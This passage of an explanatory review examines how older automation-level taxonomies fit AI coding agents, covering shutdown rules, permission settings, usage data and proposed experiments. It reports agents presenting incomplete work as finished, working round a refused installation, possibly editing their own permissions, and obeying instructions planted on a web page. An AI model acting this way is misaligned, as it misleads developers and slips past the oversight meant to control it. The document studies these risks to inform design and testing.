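Under the draft, authorised people could stop a model whether it writes one email for a person to approve or works through a long task by itself, even though theIatter would rank much higher on a scale of automation. The rule also covers work that a model delegates. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that any secondary AI system must honour shutdown instructions too.

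Other rules in the draft cover autonomy. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and that a model may not continue past it or restart without renewed authorisation. A company could therefore let a model work alone for longer by agreeing a later stopping point, while keeping the same right to interrupt it.

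Authority also differs between people. The code ranks first, followed by the policies of organisations that build products with the models, and then the preferences of individual users. A web page or another AI system has no authority by default, so a model that finds an instruction on a web page to delete some files should not treat it as an order. The ten-level scale cannot represent this ranking because it refers only to "the human" and "the computer".

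Responsibility is also a separate matter. Under the draft, organisations that deploy the models are responsible for using them appropriately, and Hennis notes that the draft's chain of command does not change anyone's legal or contractual duties. An organisation could still be liable for harm done by a model that followed the chain of command perfectly.

Whether the models will be able to follow the code is an empirical question. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it was published, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft describes the draft as a goal and does not guarantee how present models perform. Hennis advises buyers to treat it as evidence of what Microsoft intends, and notes that some of its rules are specific enough to test. For example, a buyer could give a model a long task with an agreed stopping point and check whether it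 stops there.

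## Can the taxonomies describe open-ended AI assistance?

A company that agrees a stopping point with an AI model usually doesn't know in advance what the model will do to reach it. The older taxonomies depend on being able to list a system's functions before anyone uses it. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) quotes a definition from the IEC, an international standards body, that needs such a list because it defines the degree of automation as "the ratio of automatically executed functions to the total ...". A pump that performs seven of its ten functions automatically would score 0.7.

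Nobody can fix the total number of functions for a general AI agent. For example, a coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. If it writes a small program to check its own work, it adds a function that nobody planned. If seven out of ten functions were automated before, eight out of 11 are now, and the proportion rises from 0.70 to 0.73 although the person's job hasn't changed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions or all their failures.

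The taxonomies also assume a stable split of work, or at least one that changes by a known rule. In most of the experiments, automation fails by breaking down or giving a wrong cue, whereas an agent's failure can look like success. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives a different example, in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduces open-source code without crediting it or mentioning its licence. A program containing such code can pass every test and still put its owner in breach of the licence.

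### One request to a coding agent

Suppose a developer at an online shop types: "Some invoices are a penny out. Find out why and fix it." The agent may edit the project's files freely but must ask before it runs a command. Its work can be graded like this:

| Step | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Searches 400 files and reads 12 | Acquisition | High, because it filters out the rest |
| Concludes that the program rounds the tax on each item instead of on the total | Analysis | High, because it combines what it read into one diagnosis |
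| Chooses to round once, at the end | Decision | 7, because it acts and then tells the developer |
| Changes two files | Action | High |
| Runs the shop's tests | Action, but its purpose is to acquire information | 5, because it waits for approval |
| Reports what it did | No stage of its own | Helps to separate levels 7, 8 and 9 |

The levels work best for describing permissions. When a coding agent asks to run the tests, the developer has one action to consider, and the agent runs them only if the developer approves, so level 5 means the same here as it did for a submersible's route.

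*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing with three such settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. At "approve", the default, whether the agent needs permission depends on the type of action. It can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs permission to write elsewhere or to submit a computing job. Writing elsewhere is restricted because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its own permissions.

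Even for permissions, a level doesn't show how much harm a mistake can do. Level 5 could cover both deleting a file that the shop can restore in seconds and deleting its only copy of the customer records. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats reversibility as a property of the action, which stays the same whoever authorises it. A designer would need to record reversibility separately from the level.

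Stages are harder to apply to the agent's answers. If the agent writes that the totals are wrong "because the program rounds too early", it has given a diagnosis and strongly implied the repair. This matters because the critical boundary in the 2014 meta-analysis lies between analysing a situation and selecting an action. The designer could make the agent stop after its diagnosis to give the developer a chance to think, but the facts the agent chooses to include may already favour one repair. If the agent had mentioned that the payment company also rounds each item, the developer might have changed the invoice instead of the program.

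The agent may also take on subtasks that nobody assigned. Suppose the tests will not run because a software library is missing, and the agent installs a newer version that changes how the shop prints dates. Nobody had listed choosing a library version as a function, so it had no assigned level of automation. The developer may have allowed installations in general without intending this one.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also want users to be able to specify whether a refusal covers one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, if a developer refuses the installation, the agent might copy the library's code into the project instead.

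### How the split of work changes in practice

The level of automation can shift several times within one session. The agent might fix the rounding by itself, then stop to ask which rule the accountant prefers. The developer might approve five commands in a row, let the agent run the rest without asking, and then interrupt when it starts rewriting the checkout page.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, make such changes. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% among fairly new users.

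The experienced users had more automation as measured by the number of approvals, but were more involved as measured by the number of interruptions. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting. But the figures do not show whether the experienced users caught as many mistakes. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten.

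The agent also changes how work is divided between it and the user. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% of stops it sought approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent can therefore move to a lower level of automation when a task becomes hard, without the user changing any setting.

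A coarser version of the stages may still be useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to about ten actions.

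This resembles an automation profile with two entries instead of four. But an engineer can draw up an airliner's profile before the plane flies, whereas the researchers had a model read each transcript and list the decisions after the session. The coding figures describe what happened on average, but a developer can't tell from them which decisions the agent will make in a future session.

### Levels defined by the user's role

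In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their levels on the user's role instead of listing functions. They define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it work without its user, who can be a person or another AI agent. The last column of the table roughly compares their levels with the ten-level scale.

| User's role | What marks the level | Nearest levels on the ten-level scale |
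|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides. The agent helps on request, and needs approval to carry out its own suggestions | 2 to 5 |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work. The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time | No single equivalent, because they share and trade control |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over directly | Different levels for different decisions |
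| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, lacks something such as a password, or needs consent for a consequential action | 5 for actions that need consent, about 7 for the rest |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot steer it | About 8 |

The boundary between consultant and approver is the least obvious. An agent writing a report might ask a consultant what the report should contain, but it would choose a format itself and ask an approver only to confirm it.

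These roles suit a long task better than the older ten-level scale does because they describe a working relationship instead of one decision. They also include collaboration, which the older scale describes poorly. But they lose some detail. An agent that announces a command and runs it unless the user objects within ten seconds is at level 6 of the older scale but has no clear place among the five roles. The roles also don't distinguish between gathering facts and choosing what to do about them.

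*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) lists the steps of the older scale twice, once for a person who holds the decision rights and once for an AI that does. The first list includes an AI that can veto a person's choice. A program that stops a developer from publishing code with a known security flaw would fit that entry, but neither the ten levels nor the five roles covers it.

### Is autonomy a design choice?

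Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They illustrate this by describing the same model, with the same tools and research request, at all five levels. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a limited one run alone on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

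Anthropic's usage data give this argument some support. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so model capability was probably not the only cause. However, the product and the mix of users were also changing, and the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

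Capability still limits the choice, because an agent that keeps getting stuck cannot usefully work alone. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, build this limit into a procedure for ExxonMobil, where they work. They grade what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what it may do on another, and the second grade cannot exceed the first. Reviewers then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the agent needs a redesign. For example, an agent that commits code to a system with saved versions might get more freedom than an equally capable one that controls a chemical process, where nobody can undo a bad command.

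Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make the designer's choice of level official. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level, given its tools and setting. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate.

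Certificates could help a company choose agents that work together, since nothing gets done if every agent waits for an operator, and the system is hard to steer if they all work alone. Certificates would be less reliable as a measure of risk. As Feng and colleagues note, an agent that can earn money if its user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that can earn it without approval.

The test they suggest also makes capability a factor again. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a user gives it progressively more help until it reaches the mark, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks alone and 90% when a user can approve or reject its proposals. With no change to its design, the agent is at level 5 if the pass mark is 50% and at level 4 if the pass mark is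 80%.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and danger of testing the agent on real tasks. This should work well for checking whether the agent has to request approval, but it can't show whether users read the requests.

### Grading agents already in use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five roles to 30 widely used agents, relying mainly on public documents. Most covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ran from 2 to 4, and a single chat product could be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and between 3 and 5 when doing "deep research". HubSpot's business agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer set them up, and at level 5 once they responded to events automatically.

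As with cars, a level therefore makes more sense for a feature in use than for a product. The exercise could still help a company choose between products. It showed that browser agents, which operate websites, tended to give users few chances to intervene once the agents had started, while the main chat assistants waited for the next prompt.

Users may find the roles less helpful. Before their survey, Wu and colleagues tested them on three people, who found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the team replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

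Using that scale, they found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Most of the rest may reflect measurement error and how each developer treats different activities. A designer therefore can't assume that testing has one normal level of autonomy and planning another.

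The number of schemes also causes confusion. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts the car levels to agents that prepare and analyse data, and *OS-MAP* (2025) uses five levels to sort 416 computer tasks for testing agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that some schemes grade an agent's performance, some its role and others the user's role. At level 5 of the Human Agency Scale, which *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes, a person drives the work, whereas at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scheme the person only watches. A contract that requires "level 5" would therefore have to name the scheme.

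### Do the old findings carry over?

Mitchell and colleagues expect something like the lumberjack effect. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice people have for the moments when they must step in. They also criticise definitions based on the user's role for ignoring how demanding each role is. Even an "approver" has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and judge each request as an expert would.

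They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent prompts them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. This difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots, older automation and users' own reports, so it supports a hypothesis about agents more than a conclusion.

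The newer surveys fit part of that hypothesis. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions this way. An agent can therefore be nominally at level 5 while its user treats it more like level 7.

The workload results are more complicated than the old model suggests. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of developers thought agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Agents may reduce the amount of work while making the remaining work harder. The study used self-reports and did not assign developers to different levels of autonomy, so it cannot show how autonomy affected workload.

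An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, comes closer. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on another AI model to review them, and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules blocked the fewest actions that went too far. But people had explicitly approved most of those actions as they came up, so asking for approval was far from a reliable safeguard.

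None of this tests whether people recover worse after working with a more autonomous agent. The 2014 meta-analysis's result for recovery came from experiments with fixed tasks, so it is not a sound basis for predictions about coding agents. Levels can still help a company set permissions or compare two products, because neither use depends on the old correlations.

### What a new experiment would need to hold fixed

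A direct test could randomly assign developers to an agent that only suggests changes, one that asks before each action, or one that works alone and reports at the end. Random assignment matters because experienced users tend to give agents more autonomy when they can choose. Every group would need the same model version, tools, files and time limit, and equal access to the agent's changes and logs.

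The groups should also be equally skilled. Among sessions that ran into trouble in Anthropic's study of expertise, 15% of expert sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novice sessions. A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the true gap may be smaller, but the measured gap is large enough to distort a comparison between groups of unequal skill.

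The agent's mistakes also have to match across conditions, which is difficult when the same request can lead to different work each time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) matched them in a simpler task by choosing puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four, whichever kind of AI support people received. But the study had only 20 people per group, so it was likely to reveal only large differences.

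For a coding agent, researchers could record one session and replay it to every participant up to the moment of the mistake. In the invoice example, the agent might fix the rounding but forget refunds, then report that everything works. From that point, participants could question the agent, inspect the code or make the repair themselves. The replay would give everyone the same mistake, but it would also stop them from steering the agent earlier, which is one of the main ways people avoid mistakes. A second experiment with a live agent would have to test whether the result holds when participants can steer it from the start.

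As with older automation, different failures need separate tests. Researchers could switch the agent off halfway through a task and see how well people finish it by hand. They could also have the agent recommend a bad repair or present incomplete work as finished.

Loss of skill would take months to measure, and the model would have to stay the same throughout. By the end, most developers would probably be using a newer model, so researchers would need to repeat at least the shorter tests with it before applying the results.
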